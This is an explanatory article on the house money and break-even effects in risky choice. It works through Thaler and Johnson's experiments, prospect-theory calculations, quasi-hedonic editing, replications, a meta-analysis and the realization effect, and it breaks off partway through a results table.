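# The house money effect: how earlier gains and losses change risk-taking

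## What Thaler and Johnson found, and why it was a puzzle

The house money effect is the tendency of gamblers and investors to accept risks after winning money that they would otherwise refuse. The change in their total wealth is too small to explain it. The name comes from casinos, where gamblers who are ahead speak of playing with the house's money. People who have just lost money often become more cautious, but many will still take a gamble that could win back their losses, which economists call the break-even effect. Richard Thaler and Eric Johnson named both effects in their 1990 *Management Science* paper, *Gambling with the House Money and Trying to Break Even*.

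The paper begins with a visitor to Las Vegas who drops a coin into a slot machine and wins $100. Thaler and Johnson ask whether the visitor will gamble differently for the rest of the evening. They then ask the same question about a visitor who has $100 stolen from their wallet at the hotel pool, or who learns just before walking into the casino that shares they own have risen or fallen by $100 that day. The amount is the same in each case, but it is easy to picture the slot machine winner taking some of the money to the blackjack table, and much harder to picture a shareholder doing so because a stock went up.

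The house money effect is the extra risk-taking after a gain that the change in wealth cannot explain, since people may take more risks simply because they are richer. The break-even effect is a special attraction, after a loss, to gambles that could cancel the loss, rather than a general taste for risk.

### Why a past win should not matter

Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice under risk. A person who follows it gives each possible outcome a utility, averages the utilities weighted by probability, and picks the option with the highest average. In the version relevant here, the outcomes are levels of final wealth, meaning everything the person owns after the gamble.

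Most people dislike risk, and the theory explains this by the shape of the utility function. The psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1984) credit the idea to Bernoulli, who proposed that utility is a concave function of money, meaning that each extra dollar adds a little less utility than the one before. Going from $100 to $200 adds more utility than going from $1,100 to $1,200. So $800 has more than 80% of the utility of $1,000, and a person with this utility function prefers a sure $800 to an 80% chance of $1,000, even though both are worth $800 on average.

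Because only final wealth counts, winning $100 from a slot machine must have the same effect on the visitor's next bet as gaining $100 from a rising share. Both leave the visitor equally rich. Likewise, losing $100 to theft must have the same effect as losing it to a fall in the shares. The $100 is already won or lost, whatever the visitor does next, and Thaler and Johnson's abstract says normative theory implies that decision makers should consider only incremental outcomes.

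The theory's prediction is sharper still for a bet that is exactly fair, such as a coin flip to win or lose $9. Write W for the person's wealth and u for a concave utility function. Then

½u(W + 9) + ½u(W − 9) < u(W),

because the nine dollars above W add less utility than the nine dollars below it take away. The inequality holds whether W is a hundred dollars or a million. A risk-averse person therefore refuses the flip at every level of wealth, and no earlier win, however large, can turn the refusal into acceptance.

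The person only slightly prefers to refuse, though. Suppose they have $10,000 and logarithmic utility, a common textbook choice. Taking the flip is then as good as having √(10,009 × 9,991) dollars for certain, which is about 0.4 cents less than $10,000. That difference is the cost of the risk. A $30 win lowers it by roughly a thousandth of a cent, and a $30 loss raises it by about as much. If winning the flip paid $9.01 instead of $9, this person would accept in all three situations.

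Some people might take the fair flip for fun or out of boredom. This wouldn't be much of a problem for the theory, because even a slight taste for gambling would easily outweigh 0.4 cents. But that taste would outweigh 0.4 cents after a loss as well as after a win, so the theory has a problem only if winners and losers of $30 behave very differently when offered the same flip.

Assuming that risk aversion falls steeply as people get richer doesn't solve the problem. *Prospect Theory and Asset Prices* (Barberis, Huang and Santos, 2001) explains that a utility function curved enough to make people noticeably bolder after a $20 gain, whatever wealth they started from, makes false predictions about large gambles. To get a sense of the scale, take the simple utility function u(x) = −e^(−ax), under which a person is equally averse to a given risk at every level of wealth. If this person would pay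 only 50 cents to avoid the $9 flip, a must be about 0.0124. With that value, the person would also turn down a coin flip that loses $60 on tails and wins a billion dollars on heads, which nobody would do. Even if a gain did make people less risk-averse, they would still be risk-averse and would still refuse a fair bet.

### Gains, losses and mental accounts

Kahneman and Tversky had already proposed a rival theory in 1979. In prospect theory, people do not value levels of wealth. They value gains and losses, which they count from a reference point, often whatever they have at the moment. Barberis and colleagues reproduce the formula that Tversky and Kahneman proposed in 1992 on the basis of experiments:

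v(x) = x^0.88 for a gain of x

v(x) = −2.25 × |x|^0.88 for a loss

The exponent of 0.88 makes the curve flatten slowly in both directions, so the second $100 won or lost matters less than the first. The factor of 2.25 represents loss aversion, with a loss weighing more than twice as much as a gain of the same size. Prospect theory also includes the way people distort probabilities, but ignoring this makes little difference for bets like the ones below.

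Someone with no earlier gain or loss values winning the $9 flip at 6.9 and losing it at −15.6. The average is −4.3, compared with zero for not betting, so this person strongly prefers to refuse, whereas the logarithmic bettor would only slightly prefer to. Loss aversion can make a small bet unattractive to a person of any wealth.

The calculation is less obvious for a person who has just won $30, because the formula does not specify whether the reference point moves after a win. If it has moved up to include the winnings, losing the flip counts as a loss of $9. If it has stayed where it was before the win, losing the flip only reduces a gain from $30 to $21, and loss aversion does not apply.

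Thaler proposed that people keep mental accounts, notional pots in which they group some gains and losses and keep them apart from other money. The $100 from the slot machine goes into the pot for the evening's gambling, where it can soften later losses at the tables. The shares belong to a different pot, perhaps one for savings, and the visitor may not think of them in the casino. The stolen $100 is harder to place because the visitor lost it on the trip but not by gambling.

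Accounts also have opening and closing times, and horse racing is the standard example. William McGlothlin, in *Stability of Choices among Uncertain Alternatives* (1956), and Mukhtar Ali, in *Probability and Utility Estimates for Racetrack Bettors* (1977), noticed that betting shifts toward long shots, the horses least likely to win, in the last race of the day. Bettors can neglect favorites so much that some later researchers found it profitable to bet on the favorite to finish in the top three, even after the track took its cut.

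Expected utility over total wealth doesn't explain the shift, since the last race is much like the first and there will be more races tomorrow. The shift makes sense if bettors keep a separate mental account for each day and hate to close it with a loss. Because of the track's cut, most of them are behind by late afternoon. Reading the Markets' *Risk aversion, gambling with the house's money, and playing long shots* (2009) quotes Thaler and Johnson's explanation of why long shots in particular should appeal to these bettors. A bettor who is $30 down could stake $30 on a favorite at even money, but losing would leave him $60 down. A $2 bet at 15 to 1 would also win $30, and losing it would add only $2 to his losses.

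The racing evidence is indirect. Odds reflect the bets of the whole crowd, so they do not reveal which bettors were behind, and they would move in the same direction if cautious bettors tended to leave early. An experimenter can avoid that problem by deciding who wins and who loses before offering the next bet.

### The three choices

Thaler and Johnson ran such experiments on what Barberis and colleagues describe as a large sample of Cornell undergraduates and MBA students, mostly with two-digit dollar amounts. The best-known results come from three choices that Thaler reported again in *Mental Accounting Matters* (1999), a review of his work on mental accounts. He describes the subjects there as MBA students playing for real money.

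In one problem, the students had just won $30 and could either stop or take a 50:50 bet to win or lose $9. Seventy percent took the bet. When they had just lost $30 instead, only 40% took the same bet. In the third problem, they had also just lost $30 and chose between a sure $10 and a 33% chance of winning $30, with nothing otherwise. Sixty percent chose the gamble.

The exact percentages are a little uncertain. Reading the Markets, which draws on the 1990 paper, gives 77% for the bet after a win and about 70% for the gamble that could restore the $30. Its figure for the bet after a loss matches the one in Thaler's review. The differences don't change the direction of any result.

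The main finding is the gap between 70% and 40%. The bet was the same in both situations, and the students' wealth differed by only $60, which changes the cost of the risk by a few thousandths of a cent for the logarithmic bettor with $10,000. The past result therefore mattered, but the comparison doesn't show whether winners grew bolder, losers grew more timid, or both. Separating these requires a group that has neither won nor lost.

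Thaler and Johnson thought that a loss hurts less after earlier gains because, until the winnings run out, the gambler experiences it only as a smaller gain. They also thought that a loss hurts more than usual when it follows another loss.

The difference between the two bets offered to losers helps explain why most of the students who had lost $30 gambled in the last problem. Winning the $9 flip would still have left a student $21 down, and losing it would have left them $39 down. The 33% chance of $30 could erase the loss and could not add to it, while the sure $10 would have left the student $20 down. Barberis and colleagues conclude that prior losses lead to risk-seeking only in special situations like this, where people have a good chance of breaking even and little more to lose, and that people are otherwise usually more cautious after a loss.

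It was unclear from the start how far the results applied outside the laboratory. *Testing the House Money & Break Even Effects on Blackjack Players* objects that they came from hypothetical surveys and small laboratory experiments, which lacked the realism of actual gambling. The real-money sessions partly answer this objection, since the students had something at stake, but $9 is still a small sum. Li and Feldman have since repeated the problems from Thaler's 1999 review, and Peer Community in Registered Reports, a scientific reviewing service, accepted their replication.

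### The trouble for prospect theory

Expected utility theory fails to explain these results, as already described. The simplest forms of prospect theory also fail, even though prospect theory has gains and losses built into it.

Suppose first that people merge the past result with the new gamble, measuring both from where they stood before the first win or loss. A student who has won $30 then compares a sure $30, worth 19.95 on the formula above, with an even chance of $39 or $21, worth 19.85 on average, and narrowly prefers to refuse the gamble. After a $30 loss, staying at −$30 is worth −44.88 and the gamble averages −44.66, so the student accepts. Merging therefore predicts caution after a win and risk-taking after a loss, the reverse of what most of the students did with the $9 bet. It does correctly predict that students will take the gamble that could restore the $30, because a sure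 $10 would leave them at −$20, worth −31.4, while the gamble averages −30.1.

Suppose instead that people judge each gamble without regard to earlier results. Then the students should refuse the $9 flip whatever came before, and they should also take the sure $10, which has a value of 7.6, compared with 6.6 for the gamble. This prediction fits only the students who were cautious after losing.

| Choice | Share who gambled | Expected utility (risk-averse) | Prospect theory, past result merged | Prospect theory, fresh start |
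|---|---|---|---|---|
| After winning $30: 50:50 bet of $9 | 70% | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| After losing $30: 50:50 bet of $9 | 40% | Refuse | Gamble | Refuse |
| After losing $30: 33% chance of $30, or a sure $10 | 60% | Refuse | Gamble | Refuse |

None of the three predicts that most people will take the $9 bet after a win, the result that gave the paper its title.

Barberis and colleagues do not think this refutes prospect theory. They argue that readers who take the theory to imply that losers seek risk are assuming, without saying so, that people merge successive outcomes. Tversky and Kahneman had noted in 1981 that they developed the theory for single gambles, and that applying it to a series would have to wait for evidence about how people think about a series. Merging every outcome would also conflict with the theory, because an investor who added up many years of stock market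 gains and losses would in effect be valuing a level of wealth, which prospect theory says people do not do.

The theory had no rule for when a past result affects the next choice and when people ignore it. Thaler and Johnson proposed one, which they called quasi-hedonic editing. Under this rule, people combine a past result with some outcomes of the next gamble but not with others.

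## Theories of how a past result enters the next choice

Quasi-hedonic editing modifies Thaler's 1985 idea that people group their gains and losses in whichever way makes them happiest. Because the value function flattens as gains or losses grow, two separate wins feel better than one win of the same total, while two losses hurt less when combined. A small loss after a larger gain hurts least when it is subtracted from the gain, because loss aversion then doesn't apply.

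Thaler and Johnson found that people follow only part of this idea. They asked Cornell students to compare losing $9 with losing $9 after some other result. Li and Feldman (2025) list the original answers alongside those from their own replication in *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms*. Seventy percent of the undergraduates and 84% of the MBA students said that a $9 loss by itself hurts more than the same loss after a $30 gain. These answers fit the idea, because under the formula a $9 loss by itself lowers value by 15.6, while a fall from $30 to $21 lowers it by only 5.4.

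The answers about two losses did not fit the hedonic rule. If people combined the losses, a $9 loss after a $30 loss would reduce subjective value by about 12 units, compared with 15.6 for a $9 loss alone. But 55% of the undergraduates and 75% of the MBA students said the $9 loss hurts more after the earlier loss. The rule is called only "quasi" hedonic because people don't seem able to combine losses even when doing so would make them feel better.

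The size of the earlier loss made little difference when the loss was small. In a second group of MBA students, between 62% and 65% said that losing $9 hurts more after a loss of $9, $18, $36 or $45 than by itself. After a $1,000 loss, half said the $9 hurts more by itself and a third said it hurts more after the earlier loss. When Li and Feldman put the questions to about 250 Americans online, 82% said the $9 loss hurts more by itself than after a $30 gain, much as the MBA students had, and 86% said it hurts more after a $30 loss, a larger share than in either original group. The numbing effect of a large loss did not reappear, since 79% said the $9 hurts more after losing $1,000.

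### The rule applied to the three choices

Under quasi-hedonic editing, people subtract a new loss from earlier winnings as long as the winnings cover it, but they do not combine a new loss with an earlier one. They count a new gain separately unless it is large enough to cancel an earlier loss and let them break even, in which case they set it against that loss.

Take the student who has won $30 and considers the $9 flip, with probabilities at face value:

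Win: v(30) + v(9) = 19.95 + 6.91 = 26.86

Lose: v(21) = 14.57

Gambling has an average value of 20.7, compared with 19.95 for keeping the $30, so the student accepts. A win would bring the full pleasure of a new $9 gain, while a loss would bring only the mild disappointment of a smaller gain. The table compares this rule with the two simpler ways of applying prospect theory. Each cell lists the value of gambling, then the value of declining.

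| Choice | Gamble judged alone | Past result added to every outcome | Quasi-hedonic editing | What most students did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After winning $30: 50:50 bet of $9 | −4.3 / 0 | 19.85 / 19.95 | 20.7 / 19.95 | Gambled |
| After losing $30: 50:50 bet of $9 | −4.3 / 0 | −44.7 / −44.9 | −49.2 / −44.9 | Declined |
| After losing $30: 33% chance of $30, or a sure $10 | 6.6 / 7.6 | −30.1 / −31.4 | −30.1 / −37.3 | Gambled |

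Only quasi-hedonic editing matches all three choices. In the losers' $9 flip, winning cannot cancel the earlier $30 loss, so the break-even provision doesn't apply. The loss is valued separately, and the flip adds its usual −4.3. In the last choice, the provision applies to the $30 prize but not to the sure $10, which counts as a separate small gain. This makes the prize much more attractive, because erasing a $30 loss is worth 44.9, while winning $30 with no earlier loss is worth only 19.95.

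The rule could be expected to fit the three choices, because it has many provisos and Thaler and Johnson had the students' ratings to guide them. But it also predicts how people will respond to other bets. After a $30 win, a person should accept a fair coin flip for any stake x below $30, because two separate gains of x and 30 − x are together worth more than a single gain of 30. At a stake of exactly $30, this advantage disappears and the person should be indifferent. Above $30, losing would take some of the person's own money, so loss aversion returns.

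### A test of the rule

Peng, Miao and Xiao (2013), in *Why are gainers more risk seeking*, objected that nobody had checked whether people who think in this way gamble more. Across their studies, they asked 915 Chinese university students about hypothetical bets. They found the house money effect in the first study, in which 380 male undergraduates at a military medical university each answered one question. Of those who imagined having just won ¥100 on a coin flip, 52% said they would bet ¥100 again. Of those who imagined having ¥100 of ordinary allowance in their pocket, 34% said they would bet it.

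Other students saw the same final outcomes, worded so that the amounts were already separated as quasi-hedonic editing would separate them. They chose between a sure allowance of ¥100 and a gamble with equal chances of nothing and of ¥100 now plus another ¥100 later. Only 27% took the gamble. When the amounts were added together, as a sure ¥100 against an even chance of ¥200, 32% took it. If quasi-hedonic editing explained why winners take more risk, the first wording should have made these students take more risk too.

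The result is weaker evidence against the rule than it seems. The stake equaled the winnings, which is exactly where the rule implies indifference. Under prospect theory, people also treat a 50% chance as somewhat less than 50%, which would tip them toward refusing. The wording also replaced a game with an allowance and delayed part of the payment. A bet of ¥30 after a win of ¥100 would have been a fairer test.

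Peng and colleagues then asked 40 postgraduates to imagine winning ¥100 and losing it on the next flip. Eighty percent thought of the second result as losing the ¥100 they had won, rather than as a gain shrinking to zero, and 88% said they would be unhappy. This suggests that the reference point had moved up to include the winnings. But when asked about the two rounds together, 83% described the result as no gain or loss overall, which is much closer to what Thaler and Johnson proposed. People may well hold both views, and a questionnaire can't show which one they use when they bet.

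Peng and colleagues prefer the explanation that losing gambling winnings is still a loss, but a less painful one. They class winnings with windfalls, money that arrives without work or risk, such as a gift, and think people value such money less. In one of their later questions, a student has ¥200 after winning a bet and must set aside ¥100 for their mother's birthday present. 46% would bet the remaining ¥100 when it was gambling winnings, compared with 32% when it was allowance. The student has the same money and the same history in both cases, so this is good evidence that labels matter, at least to people answering hypothetical questions, though it doesn't show that winnings and gifts have the same effect.

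### Softer losses and expected risks

Loss aversion can also fall after a gain without any special feeling about where the money came from. In Barberis, Huang and Santos's 2001 model of the stock market, past gains give the investor a cushion against later losses. Losses within the cushion weigh no more than equal gains, and any part of a loss beyond it weighs the usual 2.25 times as much as an equal gain. After past losses, this multiple is higher.

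The model is easy to apply to the students because it leaves out the curve of the value function. After a $30 win, the $9 flip is worth ½ × 9 − ½ × 9 = 0, the same as declining, so even a slight taste for gambling is enough to make someone take it. After a $30 loss, the flip is worth less than −5.6. The model therefore explains the gap between winners and losers. It doesn't explain the break-even effect, since a 33% chance of $30 is worth 9.9 and the sure $10 is worth 10. A cushion also can't explain the answers to the birthday present question, in which the earlier win was the same for everyone and only the label on the remaining money changed.

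*Reference-Dependent Risk Attitudes* (2007), by Kőszegi and Rabin, instead uses a person's recent expectations as the reference point. An employee who expected a salary of $50,000 experiences $40,000 as a loss, whatever they earned before. Someone who expected several possible outcomes compares the actual result with each of them.

Suppose that losses weigh twice as much as gains and that value is otherwise proportional to dollars. Someone who didn't expect to gamble values the $9 flip at ½ × 9 − ½ × 18 = −4.5, and refuses. For someone who expected to take the flip, going home with nothing is $9 worse than winning and $9 better than losing, so refusing is also worth ½ × 9 − ½ × 18 = −4.5. Taking the flip averages −4.5 too, so this person no longer prefers to refuse. Kőszegi and Rabin compare this to an endowment effect, the tendency to value something more once one has it, with a risk as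 the thing already owned.

This may explain much of why people bet in casinos, but it applies equally to winners and losers. The theory can predict a difference between them only if expectations lag behind events. If expectations lag after a loss, people will gamble to get back to where they expected to be, as in the break-even effect, but they should then also take the $9 flip, which most losers refused. The theory could fit both $9 choices if people were slow to get used to a win and quick to get used to a loss. Peng and colleagues cite evidence that suggests the opposite. In 2008, Arkes, Hirshleifer and colleagues asked people what new stock price would please or upset them as much as the last change had, and inferred from the answers that people adapt to gains more readily than to losses.

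### Whether the past should count

All these theories describe how people choose, and someone who follows any of them might still be making a mistake. Thaler and Johnson give the example of a manager who has lost $10 million and must choose between two new projects. Suppose, for illustration, that one project earns a sure $5 million and the other has an even chance of earning $10 million or nothing.

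If the report describes the outcomes as changes, the manager chooses between a sure gain and a risky one. With amounts in millions, the value function gives 4.1 for the safe project and 3.8 for the gamble, so the manager chooses the safe project. If the report describes them as final positions, the safe project leaves the manager $5 million down, while the gamble offers an even chance of being level or still $10 million down. The values are then −9.3 and −8.5, so the manager gambles, even though the projects are the same. Under expected utility theory, both descriptions lead to the same choice, and it is hard to see why a firm would want its investments to depend on which one appears in the report.

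The usual advice is to ignore the $10 million, since it is gone whichever project is chosen. Mark Machina disputed the general principle behind this advice in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-Expected Utility Models of Choice Under Uncertainty* (1989), arguing that a risk someone has borne can still matter after it is over. His best-known example is a mother with one treat and two children, who would rather toss a coin than hand the treat to either child. The daughter wins the toss. The son then asks for another, pointing out that his mother prefers tossing to giving. She refuses, and most people would think her reasonable, because he has had his chance.

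More broadly, Machina wanted to defend people who keep to their plans. According to *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice* (Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues, 2023), he considered departing from a plan undesirable and proposed to prevent it by dropping the assumption that earlier decisions are irrelevant to later ones.

This argument justifies only part of the house money effect. It applies to a gambler who decides before the evening starts to bet more when ahead, and then does so, but not to a student who is handed an unexpected $30 and then offered a bet, because the student has no plan to keep to. It also gives no reason to treat slot machine winnings differently from a rise in one's shares, since the shareholder took a risk too. Nor does it justify the manager's choices, since the manager's history is the same under both descriptions.

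### What gamblers plan and what they do

There are theoretical reasons to doubt that gamblers keep to their plans. In *A Model of Casino Gambling*, Barberis (2009) imagines a casino that offers only 50:50 bets of a fixed size. The gambler follows prospect theory and cares about the total won or lost on leaving. Loss aversion would make the gambler refuse a single bet on its own, but they may still enter the casino because they can plan when to stop.

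The gambler usually prefers a plan of carrying on while winning and leaving once losses build up. With at most two $10 bets on coin flips, for example, the gambler leaves after losing the first and bets again after winning it. This gives a one in two chance of losing $10, a one in four chance of breaking even and a one in four chance of winning $20. The average result is still zero, but the plan now resembles a lottery ticket, with a limited loss and a small chance of a larger win.

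Probability weighting makes this plan attractive, because in prospect theory people give unlikely extreme outcomes more weight than their probability warrants. With the weighting function and median estimate that Barberis takes from Tversky and Kahneman, the 1 in 32 chance of winning five bets in a row gets a weight of about 9%, three times its actual probability. After four wins, though, the fifth is an even chance with a weight of only about 44%, so the gambler no longer overweights the win that made the plan appealing.

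At that point, because of the curve of the value function, a gambler who is well ahead prefers to stop and keep the gain, while one who is behind prefers to keep betting for a chance to break even. This is the reverse of the plan. People who don't foresee the reversal enter the casino. Those who do will almost always stay away unless they can commit to the plan in advance, for instance by bringing a little cash and leaving their bank card at home.

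Heimer and colleagues tested these predictions in a series of experiments with 2,621 participants. For the main experiment, they recruited 295 people online and assigned them to three groups. Each bet was a coin flip for 50 cents with an average return of zero. One group could take a single flip. Another received $13 and could take up to 26 flips, stopping at any time. The last group faced the same 26 flips but first had to set a maximum gain and a maximum loss, and their betting ended automatically when they reached either.

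Of the 99 people who had to set binding limits, 94 chose to play. That share was 13 percentage points higher than in the group that could keep playing without limits. The group offered a single flip was the least willing to start. Among the 94, 84% set a tighter limit on losses than on gains, while 7% did the opposite. The average limits were a loss of $4.20 and a gain of $7.99.

In actual play, however, people in the group without limits were over 20 percentage points more likely to continue after losing the first flip than after winning it. The planned limits would have produced a gain 40% of the time and a loss 49% of the time, with gains larger than losses. Actual play produced a gain 48% of the time and a loss 36% of the time, with a tail of large losses.

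The $13 was a windfall, which could have made everyone bolder. In versions without the upfront payment, only 24% took the single flip, but the differences between the groups remained. In another version, where participants could override their limits, just as many started playing, and 81% of those who reached a limit went past it.

The team also had records from an online brokerage with 187,521 traders, who mostly bet on exchange rates with borrowed money. The brokerage required them to set a gain limit and a loss limit for each position but let them change the limits later. By default the two were equally far from the opening price. Of the traders, 46% most often set a tighter limit on losses and 32% most often set a tighter limit on gains, a much weaker preference than in the experiment. Their later behavior showed a clearer pattern. Traders who were losing tended to push the loss limit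 further away, and those who were winning tended to sell before reaching the gain limit. With borrowing taken into account, the median position opened with a gain limit 3.9 percentage points wider than its loss limit and closed with a loss limit 5.5 points wider than its gain limit. The version in the *American Economic Review* (2025) reports the same reversal.

The quirks of prospect theory affect both the plans and the later choices, so it isn't obvious that the plans are right and the departures from them wrong. To investigate, Heimer and colleagues asked another 160 people, after the first flip, for the most they were willing to win or lose in total, counting the result so far. The available options were unchanged, as they are when the manager's projects are redescribed, but people now chose to risk more after a win than after a loss, in line with the plans others had made beforehand.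 This supports treating the plan as what people want when they consider the whole outcome, though the evidence comes from one wording of the question.

The plans resemble the house money effect, but the actual play contradicts it. People stopped sooner after winning, whereas most of the 1990 students took the $9 bet. This may be because the gains and losses here were unrealized until the person stopped playing or closed the position.

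## Later experiments: how large the effect is and when it reverses

Like the coin-flip players who stopped sooner after a win, the 504 Americans in Li and Feldman's online study departed from the 1990 pattern. Li and Feldman gave them the three choices from Thaler's review, and most people refused the gamble in each one. After imagining a $30 win, 28% took the 50:50 bet of $9, compared with 70% of the original students. After imagining a $30 loss, 17% took the same bet, compared with 40% of the students, and 24% preferred a 33% chance of $30 to a sure $10, compared with 60%. Reviewers had approved the study plan before Li and Feldman collected any data, which left them little room to choose an analysis for its results.

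The most surprising of the original results, that a majority chose to gamble after a win, therefore did not replicate. Winners were still more likely than losers to gamble, though the difference shrank from 30 percentage points to 11. So many people answered both questions that chance is very unlikely to explain this difference. It may be slightly understated, because the same people answered all three questions and some may have wanted to be consistent.

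The whole sample seems to have been cautious. Elsewhere in the survey, only 25% said they would accept a coin flip that wins $200 or loses $100, which gains $50 on average. Next to that, 28% acceptance of a small bet that gains nothing on average doesn't look low. The comparison is rough, since a $100 loss is more worrying than a $9 one. Because Li and Feldman did not offer the $9 bet to anyone without an earlier win or loss, it is still unclear whether winning made people bolder or losing made them more timid.

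Li and Feldman also doubt that the chance to break even explains the losers' choices. They think people care more about whether the gamble could make things worse. Somewhat more people took the 33% chance of $30, which could not add to the loss, than the $9 bet, which could. But the 33% chance was also the only one of the two that could win back the full $30, so the comparison fits both explanations. A better test would offer people who have lost $30 a gamble that could neither add to the loss nor fully recover it, such as a one in three chance of $20 instead of a sure $6.50. When the survey offered a sure $100 or an even chance of $200, with no earlier loss, 16% gambled. If these people usually treat gambles with no downside that way, the earlier loss raised the share who gambled by about eight percentage points, so there may be a small break-even effect.

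The change from real to imagined money may have weakened both effects. The students in *Gambling with the House Money and Trying to Break Even* played for real money, whereas someone who imagines losing $30 has nothing to win back. Real money isn't necessary for the house money effect, though, since Peng and colleagues found it with imagined bets. Li and Feldman's participants also differed from the MBA students in age (43 on average) and answered during the COVID-19 pandemic, which may have made people more cautious.

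The ratings of how much a $9 loss hurts replicated better than the choices did. Seven of the ten comparisons matched the original results, and the three that didn't all involved an earlier loss of $250 or $1,000. When asked directly, 73% of participants said that losing $9 hurts more after a $1,000 loss than after a $30 loss, the reverse of the original numbing effect.

Another result from the same survey is more damaging to quasi-hedonic editing, which relies on people enjoying separate gains more than combined ones. In the original study, 64% of participants thought that a person who wins $50 and $25 in two lotteries is happier than one who wins $75 in a single lottery. Only 35% of Li and Feldman's participants thought so, and 52% saw no difference. If people don't get extra pleasure from separate gains, the prospect theory formula values the $9 flip after a $30 win at 19.85 instead of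 20.7. Keeping the $30 is worth slightly more, at 19.95, so quasi-hedonic editing would no longer predict that winners gamble.

### The average across studies

*The role of mental accounting in risk-taking and spending* (Dan, 2025) combined 75 results from 36 published articles to estimate the usual size of the effect. For 57 of the results, researchers had measured an amount, such as the size of a bet. Dan expressed these results as Hedges' g, the difference between the averages of two groups divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction for small samples. If people usually bet about $5, with a standard deviation of $2, a g of 0.5 means the group with house money bets $1 more.

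The average g was 0.37, which is 74 cents more in the same example. An effect of this size puts the average person with house money above about 64% of the comparison group. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.22 to 0.51, so there is little doubt that the average of these published results is above zero.

The results varied a great deal, however. The prediction interval, the range in which Dan would expect the true effect in a new study to fall, ran from −0.61 to 1.35. It is much wider than the confidence interval because it includes the real differences between studies as well as the uncertainty about their average. If the true effects follow a bell curve, these figures imply that the effect would be reversed in roughly one new study in five, with people becoming more cautious or spending less.

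Some of the variation was related to setting, participants and year. The average effect was 0.51 in questionnaires, 0.43 in laboratory experiments and 0.17 in field experiments, where it was not statistically significant. The large effect in questionnaires is evidence against the idea that the replication's results were weak because the money was imaginary. Students showed a larger effect than the general public (0.50 against 0.14), and studies from before 2009 showed a larger one than studies from after 2020 (0.64 against 0.18). These differences overlap, because laboratory experimenters mostly recruit students. When Dan analyzed year, age group, setting and region together, only year remained significant, and barely.

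Small studies also reported larger effects than big ones, possibly because small studies with disappointing results often stay unpublished. Dan estimated the missing studies' results and added them, which reduced g to 0.07 (confidence interval −0.11 to 0.25). A second method gave the same estimate. But small studies may also find larger effects because many are laboratory experiments with students, in which case the correction goes too far. Dan concludes that the general effect is probably above zero but very weak.

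The other 18 results came from choices between two options, such as a lottery ticket or a sure payment. After leaving out two extreme results, Dan found that people with house money were 1.33 times as likely to choose the risky or expensive option. The ratio was 1.40 in questionnaires and 1.14 in laboratory experiments. There were no field experiments of this kind.

None of these averages measures quite what Thaler and Johnson meant, because Dan defines the house money effect broadly enough to include spending as well as risk-taking, and windfalls as well as gambling winnings. One study Dan describes involved no gambling and found that students spent more of a tuition refund when they heard it called a bonus than when they heard it called a rebate. Dan found no significant difference between spending and risk-taking but did not compare windfalls with winnings.

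### Windfalls and winnings

Jelschen and Schmidt (2023), in *Windfall gains and house money*, made that comparison with 241 students at Kiel University in Germany. Each student received €8 and could buy up to ten lottery tickets in each of two rounds. A ticket cost 40 cents and had a 50% chance of paying €1, for an average gain of 10 cents. All of a student's tickets in a round won or lost together, and the student learned the first round's result before buying tickets for the second.

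The groups differed in how they got the €8. One received it just before the lottery, another received it a week earlier, and another earned it by filling in questionnaires for about half an hour. Students who had just received the money bought the most tickets in the first round, and those who had earned it bought the fewest. Of the 60 students who had just received the money, 17 bought all ten tickets and everyone bought at least one. Of the 58 who had earned it, 5 bought all ten and 9 bought none. In *Easy Money, Cheap Talk, or Peeling Spuds*, Hvide and Odean (2023) also compared windfalls with money earned by physical work, and they describe the differences in risk-taking as dramatic.

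Winning the first round, by contrast, did not lead Jelschen and Schmidt's students to buy significantly more tickets in the second, and losing did not lead them to buy significantly fewer. Windfalls may already have made some students as bold as they were going to get, but that would not explain why students who had earned their €8 did not become bolder after winning either. This result is a reason to doubt Peng and colleagues' view that people treat winnings like any other windfall.

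A fourth group of students received the money and chose their first-round tickets a week ahead, then could revise their choice. Unlike the other groups, they bought fewer tickets in the second round whether they had won or lost. Jelschen and Schmidt suspect that many had kept their original choice to be consistent and felt free to change only after the first round.

The lack of an effect in the main groups is weaker evidence than the difference between windfalls and earned money. After excluding students who bought no tickets or all ten, Jelschen and Schmidt had only 44 left in the group that had worked for their money, split between winners and losers. A moderate effect could easily go undetected in a group that small.

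Individual students did react to the first result, though in different directions. An additional 33 students chose their second-round tickets before learning whether they had won the first round. They changed their choices less than students who knew the result. Jelschen and Schmidt suggest that some people expect a lucky streak to continue while others expect it to end, so their reactions cancel out in the average.

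### Paper and realized results

Jelschen and Schmidt settled up only after the second round, so the first-round gains and losses were still on paper when students bet again. In *The Realization Effect*, Imas (2016) argued that people take more risk while a loss is still on paper and less once it is realized, meaning they have paid it, and that this difference explains why some researchers had found more risk-taking after a loss and others less.

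The first experiment had four rounds. In each, participants could stake some of their money on the roll of a die, with a one in six chance of getting back seven times the stake. After the third round, half of the participants settled up. Those who had lost money took it out of an envelope and handed it to the experimenter. The other half only heard how much they had won or lost so far. Among people who had lost all three rounds, those with a paper loss raised their stake in the fourth round by an average of 23 cents, while those who had paid lowered it by 15 cents.

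Imas explains the difference by what happens to the mental account. While a loss is on paper, the account stays open and people combine the loss with the next bet. Payment closes the account and moves the reference point to what they have left. Suppose someone has lost $3 and considers staking 50 cents. Winning would bring in exactly $3 after subtracting the stake. With the value function used earlier and probabilities at face value, the calculation is:

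Paper loss: ⅙ × v(0) + ⅚ × v(−3.50) = −5.65 for betting, and v(−3) = −5.92 for stopping

Realized loss: ⅙ × v(3) + ⅚ × v(−0.50) = −0.58 for betting, and 0 for stopping

The person bets while the loss is on paper and stops after paying it. This gives prospect theory a rule it had lacked for when people merge past results with new ones. The rule does not explain all of the 1990 results, because most losers refused one gamble and took the other, which neither an open nor a closed account predicts.

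Merkle, Müller-Dethard and Weber (2020), in *Closing a mental account*, repeated the experiment with 203 students in Mannheim, who received €8 and could stake up to €2 per round. They also analysed the winners in both their own data and Imas's, since Imas had left winners out. In two further experiments with 304 people, they replaced the one-in-six chance of winning with a one-in-two chance of getting back 2.33 times the stake, or a five-in-six chance of getting back 1.4 times the stake. All three bets gained about 17% on average. The table lists the average change in stake from the third round to the fourth.

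| Chance of winning | Experiment | Result so far | Change if on paper | Change if realized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | Imas | Loss | +$0.23 | −$0.15 |
| 1 in 6 | Imas | Gain | +$0.47 | −$0.08 |
| 1 in 6 | Merkle and colleagues | Loss | +€0.04 | −€0.12 |
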